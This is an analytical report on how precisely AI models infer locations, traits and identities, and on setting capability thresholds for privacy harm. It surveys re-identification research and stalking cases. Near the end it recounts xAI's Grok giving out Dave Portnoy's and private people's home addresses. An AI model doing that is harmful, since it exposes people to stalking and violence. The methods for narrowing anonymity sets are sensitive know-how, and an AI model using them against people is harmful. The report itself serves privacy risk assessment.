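# When AI inference becomes precise enough to harm privacy: setting and forecasting capability thresholds

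## What is being inferred, and what a capability threshold is

AI models can work out facts that people never stated, such as where someone took a photograph, what job an anonymous writer does, or who owns a pseudonymous account. Privacy researchers call this *inference*. Investigators did it by hand long before language models existed, and a model that does it badly poses little danger. A *capability threshold* is an attempt to mark in advance the point at which a model becomes good enough to pose a significant danger. It is a measured level of ability that, once reached, triggers a stated action, such as further tests or stronger safeguards before release.

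AI models can sometimes infer where an ordinary street photograph was taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 a picture from an outdoor bar near his home in El Granada, a tiny town on the Californian coast. It showed a cream-coloured house, a picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills. The model spent almost seven minutes cropping and enlarging parts of the image, then guessed Cambria, about 200 miles (320 km) away, with El Granada as its second choice. It may not have relied on the image alone, because Willison found out afterwards that o3 had access to the user's rough location. Willison also tried photographs from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, after removing the location data that a camera writes into the image file, and o3 still gave convincing answers.

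Suppose a stranger finds the El Granada picture online and wants to find whoever took it. A guess accurate to within 500 km narrows the search to a circle about the size of Turkey, which is enough to disprove a claim to be in Spain but not much else. With a guess accurate to 1 km, the stranger can search the right part of town for the fence and the hills, on foot or in street-level imagery. A guess accurate to 20 m identifies the bar itself, where the stranger might find the photographer, since people who live near a bar tend to come back to it.

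The 1 km guess is more dangerous than it may look. In 2019 a man in Japan told police that he had recognised a railway station reflected in a pop singer's eyes in a selfie. He waited at the station until she appeared, followed her home and assaulted her (RNZ, *Selfie warning*, 2019). According to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol Ena Matsuoka*, the photographs had given him the district of Tokyo and the nearest station. He found her address by following her. He used enlarged images and Google Street View without an AI model, so the case is evidence about how much spatial precision a determined person needs, not about what models add.

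### Three kinds of inference

o3 performed *geolocation*, which means estimating where someone took a photograph, or where a person is or lives. *Attribute inference* means predicting a personal trait, such as age, job, health or sexual orientation, from indirect evidence. *Identification* means attaching a name or a known account to a record or a pseudonym.

Models already do all of these with some success. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) collects a result for each from earlier work: 76.4% accuracy at inferring private attributes from pictures with no people in them; a median error of 5.46 km when o3 located photographs like those people post online; and up to 55% of targets found when linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, with nine in ten of the proposed links correct. These figures come from different studies that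 measured success differently, so they can't be used to judge which kind of inference is most advanced.

One kind of inference can help with another. Suppose the owner of an anonymous account complains about night shifts and once posted the view from a kitchen window. Attribute inference suggests a nurse in her thirties, and geolocation suggests a neighbourhood. Together they may narrow the candidates enough for a hospital's staff page to supply the name. The name can then help find an address, which is geolocation again. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, models were asked to find the homes of anonymised Twitter users from a week of posts, and they regularly tried to identify the user first without being told to. However, a correct clue to someone's identity can be a poor guide to where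 they live. One user had written a memorial post that included a grandmother's surname. Two models ran surname or genealogy searches on it and found the family's metropolitan area, but their final answers were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

A guesser moves from one kind of inference to the next by using *auxiliary information*, which is anything they already know about a target and can match against a dataset. Each new fact shrinks the *anonymity set*, the group of people who fit everything known so far. In a district with 4,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a circle of 1 km radius holds about 12,600 people and a circle of 20 m radius about five. If one person in 300 is a nurse in her thirties, learning that the target is one cuts the anonymity set for the 1 km circle from 12,600 to 42.

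An anonymity set can shrink to one person without revealing who that person is. In research on location records, *unicity* is the fraction of people in a dataset whose record is the only one that fits a given number of known points. If two known points are enough to single out 700 of 1,000 people, unicity at two points is 70%. (In some sets of phone records, four rough points single out nearly everybody.) Those 700 people remain unnamed until someone links each record to a person by other means.

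### How to measure it

The basic measure in geolocation is the *error distance*, the distance between the place a model names and the true place. Willison's first answer had an error distance of about 320 km. For a set of photographs, people usually report the *median error*, the middle value when the errors are sorted. If a model misses five photographs by 0.2, 0.8, 6, 40 and 9,000 km, its median error is 6 km. Its mean error is 1,809 km, almost all of it from one photograph. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doxing via the Lens* that when a few errors are enormous, the median hides the large failures and the mean exaggerates them.

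Errors that large do happen. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 correctly identified a photographed pub as being in Cape Town. Two other Anthropic models associated it with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. One answered Wellington and the other, after some hesitation, Melbourne, both more than 10,000 km from Cape Town.

The harm to privacy comes from accurate guesses, and it matters little whether a bad guess is off by 400 km or 10,000 km. A suitable measure is therefore the *share within 1 km*, the fraction of items a model places within one kilometre of the truth (the same measure works at any other distance). In the five-photograph example, it is two out of five, or 40%. A limit on the median error can treat two models as equal even when one is accurate more often. On Anthropic's photographs, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had almost the same median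 error, 384 and 385 km, but Sonnet 5 placed 9.9% of the photographs within 1 km and Kimi K3 placed 16.7%.

Some scoring systems barely distinguish between errors in this range. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, a test by the investigative group Bellingcat, note that the popular GeoGuessr game score is nearly the same for a guess 500 m off and one 5 km off. They added a logarithmic score, on which any tenfold reduction in error earns the same increase.

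The share of photographs that a model locates to within 1 km depends on the photographs as well as the model. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60% of one collection within 1 km and 12.5% of another. The share also depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals as misses or leaves them out, because a photograph the model declines to locate has no error distance.

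Identification needs other measures, because a name is either right or wrong. The *candidate pool*, which some papers call a gallery, is all the people or accounts among whom someone seeks a match. Imagine a pool of 10,000 professional profiles and 100 anonymous accounts whose owners are all in it. A matching system names an owner for 61 of the accounts, gets 55 of them right, and gives no answer for the other 39. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that are right, is 55 out of 61, or 90%. Its *recall*, the share of targets in the pool that it correctly identifies, is 55 out of 100, or 55%. The two trade off, since a system that answers only when the evidence is overwhelming will rarely be wrong but will find few people. Most targets stay unidentified when recall is low, but if precision is also low, a harasser may go after people who never wrote the posts.

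A related measure, *correctness* (κ), is the fraction of people in a candidate pool whom a matching method identifies correctly. If the method correctly identifies 250 people in a pool of 1,000, κ is 0.25.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and rules about use

Developers could respond to such numbers in several ways, which discussions of AI policy often conflate. The examples in the table are invented.

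| | What it fixes | A privacy example | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A level of model ability | Extra safeguards once a model places 25% of residential photographs within 100 m | A test score |
| Risk threshold | A level of expected harm | A release must not lead to more than ten additional serious stalking cases a year | The likelihood and severity of harm in the world |
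| Rule about use | What a user may do | Nobody may use the model to locate a private person without consent | What each user is doing, and why |

Risk thresholds are the oldest of these in other industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A limit of that kind states directly what people care about. The trouble is estimating the risk. Aviation has decades of accident data and well-understood ways of failing, and AI has neither, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes in Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Capability is easier to test. (So is the amount of computing power used in training, but that is a still more distant proxy for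 harm, useful mainly for picking out models that deserve a closer look.)

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then modelling how an ability could lead to harm, and using that model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. Developers would then base their decisions mainly on this capability threshold, which the risk threshold informs but does not determine.

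With made-up numbers the procedure looks like this. Say 1,000 people a year try to trace a stranger's home from a photograph. Existing tools get 5% of them within 100 m, and one in twenty of those who get that close goes on to do serious harm. If a new model gets a fraction *p* of them within 100 m, the additional victims number

1,000 × (*p* − 0.05) × 0.05.

If society will accept at most ten additional victims a year, *p* must stay at or below 0.25, which gives the capability threshold in the table. Subtracting the 5%, which includes the man in Tokyo, restricts the calculation to *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools and human effort already allow.

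The marginal risk from AI inference comes largely from the labour it saves. Anthropic argues that the work of finding people protects them more than secrecy does, since plenty of revealing data is already online or for sale, but analysts have had little time to search it. In its test of linking accounts across platforms, a typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read before any analysis. One model delivered its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Because the posts were synthetic, the test is better evidence of the model's speed than of its accuracy.

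Rules about use are attractive because they allow innocent uses, such as finding out where an old family photograph was taken, but they are hard to enforce. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026), the source of the Hacker News figure above, notes that its methods consist largely of steps that resemble benign work, such as summarising a profile. A model that refuses openly suspicious requests may therefore never receive one. Models also have difficulty judging context. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang et al., 2026) tested 14 models and found that they often revealed more about a location than people would think proper in a sensitive setting. A capability threshold doesn't require anyone to judge intent, but it also doesn't distinguish innocent uses from harmful ones.

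### Why biology and cyberattacks came first

Nine developers have published safety policies that include capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies focus on large-scale dangers to public safety and national security, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks cause severe harm, and defences against them may take a long time to prepare, so waiting for the first incident would be too late. One developer, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), considers only outcomes that are plausible, are catastrophic and meet its other criteria, and therefore prioritises cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

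A stalking case does not meet such a test, however terrible it is for the victim. Privacy harm becomes large by happening to many people, one at a time. A single pathogen could cause a catastrophe, so it makes some sense to ask whether a model could help anyone at all to make one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly ties a capability threshold to a specific threat scenario. Models have been able to help with geolocation for some time, so a threshold for it has to depend on the number of successes.

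### Gradual ability, uneven harm

That number is hard to determine from a test. Ability rises gradually. The Claude models in Anthropic's photograph test located 9.9%, 18.0%, 23.1% and 23.7% of photographs to within 1 km, and those results don't show at what point the ability becomes harmful. Harm also depends on factors outside the model. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. In the invented calculation above, if ten times as many people tried to trace strangers, there would be a hundred additional victims instead of ten, even with the same model score.

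Who the target is matters as much. Willison publishes the name of the town under his own name, so he loses little when a model guesses it. Someone who has moved away from a violent partner needs to keep their town secret. The kind of place in the photograph also matters. Luo and colleagues distinguish the temporary risk of revealing where a person happens to be from the risk of revealing a household, which lasts as long as the family lives there.

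How precise an inference must be to cause harm also depends on what the person asking already knows. Luo and colleagues tested an attacker with no auxiliary information, which they describe as a baseline, but few people trying to find a particular person know so little. A former partner may know the person's car, their job and the three towns where their relatives live. If those towns are far apart, a guess accurate to within 50 km is enough to choose between them.

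## How few location points single a person out

A phone company records the time of each call or text and the antenna that carries it. Even after the company replaces every name with a random number, its file still holds a *trace* for each customer, which is a list of points that each give a place and a time. The best-known measurement of how easily a trace can be singled out is *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which studied fifteen months of records for one and a half million people. Times were rounded to the hour, and places were no finer than the nearest antenna. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Two points were enough for about half, according to the study's curve as reproduced in the survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019).

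Each of those points is imprecise. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) uses similar phone records and puts their spatial resolution at about 1 km². A point in such data places someone somewhere in a square kilometre during a particular hour, such as between eight and nine on Tuesday morning. A model that locates a photograph to within 1 km provides a similarly precise location, but not the time. If a handful of such points can pick one person out of a million, a capability threshold set at the level of street addresses may come too late.

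### Counting the traces that fit

Unicity comes from a simple counting procedure:

1. Pick a person from the dataset at random.
2. Draw *p* points at random from that person's trace.
3. Count the traces in the whole dataset that contain all *p* points. Call this number *M*. It is at least 1, because the person's own trace always fits.
4. If *M* = 1, the person is unique for this draw.
5. Repeat for many people. Unicity at *p* points is the share of draws for which *M* = 1.

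Here is an invented dataset of four people at three times of day.

| | 8:00 | 13:00 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Harbour | Centre | Harbour |
| Ben | Harbour | Centre | Stadium |
| Carl | Harbour | University | Stadium |
| Dina | Hill | Centre | Stadium |

Suppose the two points drawn for Ben are the harbour at 8:00 and the centre at 13:00. Ana's trace contains both, so *M* is 2 and Ben is not unique. His other two pairs of points also fit somebody else. For each of Ana, Carl and Dina, two of the three possible pairs fit nobody else. Unicity at two points is therefore (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4, or 50%. At one point it is 25% and at three points 100%. Ben is unique at three points, even though he shares each hour with somebody, because nobody shares all three with him.

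In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) ran this procedure on a single day of network records from more than 30 million customers of a European operator. Comparing every trace with every other would have taken over 10<sup>15</sup> comparisons, so they drew points from 30,000 randomly chosen traces and searched for them in the full set. With times known to five minutes and places to 200 m, one point typically matched about 300 people, or one trace in 100,000. Two points typically matched about three people, and four singled out 95% of the sample.

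If people moved independently of each other, the second point would have cut the 300 candidates to practically none. But people who use the same antenna often share another later, because they are neighbours, colleagues or passengers on the same train. Unusual movements make a person easier to single out because fewer people share them. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that points from less popular places led to unique matches more often, and that points from working hours did so more often than points from the middle of the night. They also found that the people who were easiest to single out had travelled further and visited more places.

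### What blurring the data achieves

An obvious defence is to make the data coarser. In the invented dataset, merging the centre and the university into one district makes Ben's and Carl's traces identical, and three-point unicity drops from 100% to 50%. On real data the effect can be much weaker. De Montjoye and colleagues coarsened their data in both space and time and found that unicity decays approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. (A larger number means coarser data here.) Read as a simple proportion, making the data *c* times coarser gives

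new unicity ≈ old unicity × *c*<sup>−1/10</sup>.

Lengthening the time step from one hour to ten multiplies the 95% unicity for four points by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.79, which lowers it to roughly 75%. Halving unicity would take data about 1,000 times coarser, since 1,024<sup>−0.1</sup> is 0.5.

Later measurements don't follow this rule closely. When Pyrgelis and colleagues made their time step twelve times coarser, from five minutes to an hour, the share of people singled out by four points fell from 95% to 35%, where the rule predicted 74%. Four points still singled out 92% when the squares were enlarged from 200 m to 1 km, probably because antennas in much of the country stand more than a kilometre apart, so the bigger squares merged few of them. The 1/10 power is best taken as a description of one dataset and a warning that blurring can achieve surprisingly little.

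In the same experiment, extra points made up for less precise ones. With squares 25 km across, large enough to hold a city, and times precise to five minutes, ten points still singled out 64% of people. With 200 m squares and times precise only to the hour, ten points singled out 81%. Only heavy blurring of both place and time kept most people anonymous. With 125 km squares and hourly times, ten points singled out about 1%.

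### Bigger crowds

One long-running criticism of these results is that the datasets were too small. People are easier to single out in a smaller dataset, and national operators have tens of millions of customers. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this with three months of call records from one million people, measuring unicity in random samples of increasing size. With three points, unicity fell only from 0.98 among 100,000 people to 0.93 among a million. Among a million people, it was 0.69 with two points and 0.98 with four.

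El Emam, the critic they mainly had in mind, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. His method in effect assumes that everyone is either unique in the full population or has exactly one perfect double. A person whose double is missing from a sample looks unique in it, so samples overstate the share of people who are unique.

Farzanehfar and colleagues checked the method on their own data. Two points gave a unicity of 0.86 in a sample of 200,000 people. If the full population is a million, a double is missing from the sample four times in five. Writing α for the share of people who are truly unique, the method requires

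0.86 = α + 0.8 × (1 − α),

which gives α = 0.3. The unicity they actually measured at one million was about 0.7. They also proved that the method always returns the lowest value compatible with the sample. El Emam was right that a sample can't be read as if it were a population, but his correction is far too large.

Estimating unicity for more than a million people requires either a model or a bound, and Farzanehfar and colleagues provide both. Their model gives each simulated person ten connected antennas and a realistic number of calls at realistic times. It reproduces the measured curve up to a million people and predicts four-point unicity of about 0.99 for 20 million and 0.93 for 60 million. The figure for 20 million is slightly higher than the 0.98 they measured at one million. Adding people can only create more matches, so unicity can't rise with population, and the model seems to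 overestimate it slightly.

The bound needs fewer assumptions. Unicity falls more slowly as the crowd grows, so the curve cannot drop below a straight line that continues its current slope. With four points, that line gives a unicity of at least 73% for 20 million people and at least 22% for 60 million. With five points, it gives at least 87% for 60 million. This holds if the extra people come from the same population and behave independently of each other.

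The day of data from more than 30 million customers is a more direct test. Four points singled out 95% of customers when the times were accurate to five minutes, so a national crowd does not hide everybody. With hourly times, the resolution that Farzanehfar and colleagues used, the figure was 35%. This is much lower than their figures, probably because the record is shorter. Their three months contain more than 2,000 different hours and one day contains 24, so four points from one day often put a person in the same place several times. A photograph album that covers years shares the longer record's advantage for singling people out.

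### Where the curve levels off

The figures were lower in Shenzhen, in southern China. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined 34 days of call records for 4.57 million mobile users there and found that four points singled out nearly 75% of them. With more points, the share levelled off near 80%, so about a fifth of the users could not be singled out however many points a searcher had.

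How people used their phones is part of the explanation. Only 37% of the Shenzhen users made or received at least one call a day on average, compared with 80% in an earlier American dataset. Some had probably stopped using a number or had several. A customer with only a few calls leaves too few location records to stand out. Yin and colleagues suspect that population density also contributed, but it can't fully explain the result. In the American data, a person's two most visited places singled out 10% of frequent callers in Kansas City and 30% in San Francisco, even though San Francisco is far denser.

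Blurring also worked better in Shenzhen. Yin and colleagues merged the city's antennas into squares 2.8 km on a side, each about twelve times the average area per antenna (3,036 antennas in 1,952 km², or one per 0.64 km²). Four-point unicity fell from 75% to 40%, below the 58% that the 1/10 power would have predicted. Eight-point unicity fell less, from 80% to 64%.

Japanese data lie at the other extreme. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) analysed 100,000 published traces covering 75 days. One point singled out about 13% of people, two singled out 97%, and three almost everyone. When the times were only approximate ("around nine" or "during lunch"), two points still singled out between 75% and 90%, depending on how approximate they were. The small number of people in the dataset explains some of this. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that two points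 singled out 86% of people in a group of 200,000, compared with 69% in a group of a million. The Japanese traces also come from GPS, which records locations whether or not somebody makes a call.

| Study | People | Period | Time step | Two points | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Montjoye and colleagues | 1.5 million | 15 months | 1 hour | about 50% | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million | 3 months | 1 hour | 69% | 98% |
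| Yin and colleagues | 4.57 million | 34 days | time of call | – | about 75% |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | over 30 million | 1 day | 5 minutes | 35% | 95% |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | over 30 million | 1 day | 1 hour | – | 35% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 | 75 days | half an hour | 97% | nearly 100% |

The share of people whom four location points single out depends on how they call and travel, so the 95% figure is not a constant. Farzanehfar and colleagues ran their model with 63 combinations of calling and travelling habits, and at a population of 20 million, the share singled out by four points (unicity) ranged from 43% to 100%. Even 43% is a large share of a population, though, and nothing in their table suggests that a few rough points with times are harmless.

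### Home and work

The procedure so far draws points at random from a person's life. Someone looking for a particular person is more likely to know, or to be able to guess, where that person lives and works. Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, asked how many American workers share the same pair. They used census data on 103 million workers in 42 states. (The Census Bureau publishes an artificial version of the data that preserves how homes and workplaces go together, and three separate versions gave nearly identical results.)

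If a stranger knows both places to the census block, which in a city is usually one street block, the median anonymity set is 1, meaning that at least half of American workers share their pair of blocks with no one else. The median rises to 21 people for census tracts, which are roughly comparable in area to ZIP codes, and to 34,980 for counties.

Golle and Partridge liken knowing someone's census tract to knowing their location to within a kilometre or so. A typical tract is home to about 1,500 workers, so a person's home tract alone reveals little. Adding the tract where they work cuts the group to 21 for the median worker. The group is five people or fewer for 24% of workers, and only one person for 5%. Workers who live and work in different tracts are the most exposed, and they make up 94% of all workers.

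In the Japanese data, about 68% of people had a unique pair of home and work cells. Adding one more place that they visited often raised the figure to 91%, and adding two raised it to 98%. The American percentages are far lower, but they are a better guide to how exposed people are because they cover nearly the whole private-sector workforce in the states concerned. The Japanese percentages describe a sample of 100,000 people from Nagoya, a city of more than two million, and many people who are unique in the sample must share their pair with someone outside it.

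The places a person visits regularly, without times, carry less information than the same number of timed points. In Shenzhen, 17% of frequent callers could be singled out by their two most visited places, and 49% by their three most visited. But such places are much easier to learn, and they stay the same for years.

### From a unique trace to a name

Even if Ben's trace is the only one that fits, the searcher has only a random number with some places attached. To identify Ben, the known points must be correct, and they must include times if the matching relies on times. Ben must also be in the dataset, and something must connect the points or the trace to his name. The counting procedure assumes all of these conditions except the connection to his name.

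The test uses only correct points, because it draws them from the same trace it then looks for. Fiore and colleagues call this a best case for the attacker and unlikely in practice. A real attacker learns about someone's movements from another source, such as social media posts, and that source disagrees with the trace. For example, a person posts about lunch an hour after eating it, or their phone connects to an antenna across the river. Under exact matching, one such discrepancy rules out the right trace.

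Wang, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, measured how much this reduces successful matches. They took the phone traces of more than two million people in China and tried to find social media users among them, including 56,000 Weibo users with GPS points. Everyone they looked for was in the phone data, and they knew the correct matches. Fiore and colleagues report that the matching methods from earlier research scored well below 20%, even with tens of points per person. The best method, which Wang and colleagues designed to tolerate discrepancies and fill in gaps, reached 40%, whereas unicity alone would have led one to expect that nearly everyone could be singled out.

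If the target is not in the dataset, a wrong match can look exactly like a right one. Suppose two people in a city fit all the known points, and the phone company serves one resident in ten. The file will contain exactly one of the two 18% of the time, and in half of those cases it is the wrong person. High unicity does not rule out this error, because the procedure for measuring it draws every target from the file. Pyrgelis and colleagues decided against matching their traces to real anonymous posts partly because the author of a post might use another operator.

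Golle and Partridge describe an experiment in which Krumm tried to find people's names from two weeks of GPS data collected from their cars. He estimated where they lived, with a median error below 60 m, and looked up the addresses in an online telephone directory. He got the right name a little over 5% of the time, partly because of the directory's limitations and partly because the remaining location error could easily lead to the house next door.

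Sometimes a photograph or news report already identifies a person at a given place and time, and location data can then show where that person went next. New York released the times, places, fares and tips of every yellow cab ride in 2013. Fiore and colleagues recount how Tockar searched gossip blogs for reports of celebrities taking cabs and used the place and time to find the rides. He could then tell where some of them had gone and how much they had tipped. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* adds that paparazzi photographs often show the cab's identification number, which makes the ride easier to find.

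### Do the numbers overstate the danger?

These figures overstate how often a real attempt would succeed. The gap between 95% and 40% is large, and even the 40% assumes that the target is in the file. Neither figure applies to a searcher without access to phone records.

Those who take the unicity results seriously can fairly reply that matching methods improve and that longer records make matching easier. Wang and colleagues at least doubled the earlier scores by modelling the errors instead of ignoring them, using information that had been in the traces all along. Fiore and colleagues describe a study that compared the phone records of 2.8 million people in Singapore with the travel cards of 3.3 million. The researchers expected to match about 8% of people correctly from a week of data and 33% from a month, although they had no list of true matches to check against.

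Hiding where and when a dataset was collected may also protect it less than its publisher hopes. The publisher of the Japanese traces had hidden the city and the dates. Mishra and colleagues recovered the city by comparing the pattern of crowded and empty cells with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every rotation and mirror image. They recovered the dates from the days when people didn't commute. Only one period between 2015 and 2024 had public holidays that matched those days, including a one-off holiday for the emperor's enthronement, and a day of almost no movement coincided with a typhoon. Anyone who knows where a person in the dataset was at a particular time can now use that as a location point. The researchers did not link traces to identities, for ethical reasons.

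Golle and Partridge give a more general reason for caution. Nobody can list in advance all the directories and datasets a searcher might have, so they assume that if a unique link to a person exists, someone will find it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to publish a dataset, because publication can't be undone, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people will be harmed this year, which a threshold on marginal risk requires. For that estimate, unicity is better treated as an upper bound, because it is the share of people whom a searcher with perfect information about a few moments could single out.

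### From true points to a model's guesses

A model falls short of that ceiling partly because its guesses are often wrong. In Anthropic's photograph test, the best Claude model placed 23.7% of photographs within 1 km. If four photographs of the same person were independent draws from that set, all four guesses would be that close only 0.3% of the time. On the easier collection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60% within 1 km, which would raise the figure to 13%. Exact matching on four guesses would therefore fail for most people, though a searcher can do better by weighing several uncertain guesses together.

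The time is usually missing too. A model may recognise the street in an old photograph, but the picture rarely reveals the hour. The date of the post helps only if the person posted it on the spot. Without times, several pictures from the same kitchen window count as one place, and the relevant results are those for regular places, where a much lower percentage of people can be singled out.

The photographs people post are also not a random sample of their lives. A picture of a famous square is probably the easiest kind to locate, but thousands of other phones were there too. A quiet residential street is harder to recognise and reveals more about who was there. A model's average score on a mixed set of pictures may therefore be a poor measure of how well it locates the pictures that would single somebody out.

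The arithmetic of overlapping groups does carry over, especially the finding on home and work, which needs neither times nor phone records. Suppose a model narrows an anonymous writer's home to three neighbouring census tracts and the workplace to another three, leaving nine possible home-work pairs. If each pair holds the median of about 21 workers, the anonymity set is about 190 people. The description in the earlier example, a nurse in her thirties, fits one person in 300. If it also fits the writer, then on average fewer than one other person in the group will fit it.

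## Which harms need which precision

An anonymity set of 190 people protects a writer from a stranger who wants to turn up at the door, but much less from a former husband, who can recognise the name on the list. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to name the harm, the person who would cause it and what that person already knows, and then work out how precise an inference must be to enable that harm. If they start with a round number such as 1 km because it is easier, nobody can tell what the threshold protects against.

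### Naming the harm

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) sort harms into seven types by what happens to the victim. Physical harms are injury and death. Economic harms cost people money, and reputational harms damage their standing. Psychological harms include distress and the disturbance of unwanted calls. Autonomy harms interfere with people's choices, for instance when they give up lawful activities because someone may be watching. The last two types are discrimination and damage to relationships. One act can cause several types of harm. For example, doxing (publishing someone's details so that others can find and harass them) creates a risk of violence and fear of it.

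Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* (2026), which came out of a research project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists twelve risks of AI geolocation. Authoritarian surveillance, commercial exploitation and gendered threats describe who might misuse a model and against whom. Psychological and social impacts are consequences. Several others concern the model's training data, such as membership inference, which means working out whether a particular picture was in that data. A threshold on error distance does not address these training-data risks, because a model could be very poor at geolocation and still leak its training pictures.

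Privacy International's list is more useful for thinking of people who might misuse a model, and Citron and Solove's is more useful for describing what the victims would suffer. Finding the precision each harm requires still means working through the harms one by one.

### From a radius to a number of people

For harms that begin with finding someone, the first step is to turn a distance into a number of people. If *D* people live in each square kilometre, a circle with a radius of *r* kilometres holds

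*N* = π*r*²*D*.

The table applies this to a dense city district with 5,000 people per square kilometre and to farmland with 20.

| Radius | City district | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | about 15,700 people | about 63 |
| 100 m | about 157 | fewer than 1 |
| 25 m | about 10 | fewer than 1 |

Locating a photograph to within 1 km leaves many people to search through in a city, but on farmland it leaves perhaps 25 households, few enough to drive past in an afternoon. An error of 1.6 km in the countryside leaves as many people as an error of 100 m in the city. Some American privacy laws nevertheless use a single distance everywhere. A threshold could account for population density by setting a number of people, or separate distances for urban and rural photographs.

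The formula treats people as evenly spread, which is never quite true. A 25 m circle may contain a tower block or a car park. The circle also contains the target only if the guess is that accurate, and the searcher usually can't tell whether it is.

The same formula can take account of auxiliary information. If a fraction *f* of people fit the known facts, the radius that leaves *n* candidates is

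*r* = √(*n* / (π*Df*)).

In the city district, a searcher who knows nothing about the target needs a location guess accurate to 25 m to narrow the candidates to ten people. If the searcher knows the target is a nurse in her thirties, a description that fits one person in 300, a guess accurate to about 440 m is enough. Because the number of people within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, clues that rule out 99% of people allow a guess to be ten times coarser.

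### Being found at home

On 14 June 2025 a gunman killed Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband, Mark. He had already shot state senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, who survived. *Data Brokers Are a Killer's Best Friend* (Uren, 2025) reports that police found notebooks in the suspect's abandoned car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials. One notebook listed 11 people-search services, which sell home addresses and other personal details. The Minnesota Star Tribune cautions that it is unclear whether the suspect used them.

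An attack of this kind requires knowing the exact house. But the attacker knew his targets' names, and a name is often enough to buy an address, for as little as $0.95 according to *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026). In such cases, a model that can locate photographs adds almost nothing to the danger. It adds more when the attacker has a picture but no name, or a name that hundreds of people share. If the name is shared, even knowing the right town may be enough to pick out the target's address from the listings.

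Strangers do start from pictures. Komando describes the arrest of a man in Batavia, Illinois, in August 2026, near the home of a woman he had never met. He was carrying burglary tools. Police said that he had seen her on social media and then researched her address. (Komando's page calls such cases a trend on the strength of two arrests, and a company that removes people's details from data brokers sponsors it.)

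An attacker can find someone at work as well as at home. Citron and Solove recount how a man paid a data broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. A threshold that covers only residential photographs would miss much of the risk to working adults.

None of these accounts mentions AI inference. The closest case involving a model dates from 29 November 2025, when the media personality Dave Portnoy posted a picture of his vandalised front lawn in Florida. Another user asked xAI's chatbot Grok where the lawn was, and Grok replied with a street address. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, compared the picture with Google Street View and found what seemed to be the same yard. By X's count, the reply had more than 1.3 million views.

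Grok may have looked up Portnoy's address rather than inferred it from the lawn, since he had posted under his own name and newspapers had covered his purchase of the house. Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the free version also gave out private individuals' addresses with very little prompting. Sherman (2026) recounts in *Dear Chatbots* that Grok returned a correct current home address for at least ten of 33 names. A geolocation threshold would not catch this behaviour, because looking up an address requires no skill at reading images.

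Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, describes a police tool called Raven (formerly GeoSpy) that by October 2026 could identify the home in which someone took an interior photograph, apparently by using pictures from property sites such as Zillow and Airbnb. Police forces in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade have bought access to it. The article doesn't document any harm from the tool. Thresholds that rely on a gradual fall in error distance could miss a tool like this. If it works by matching a room to a listing, it may find either the exact house or nothing useful, so its median error could stay high while the number of people it exposes grows.

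### Being seen at a sensitive place

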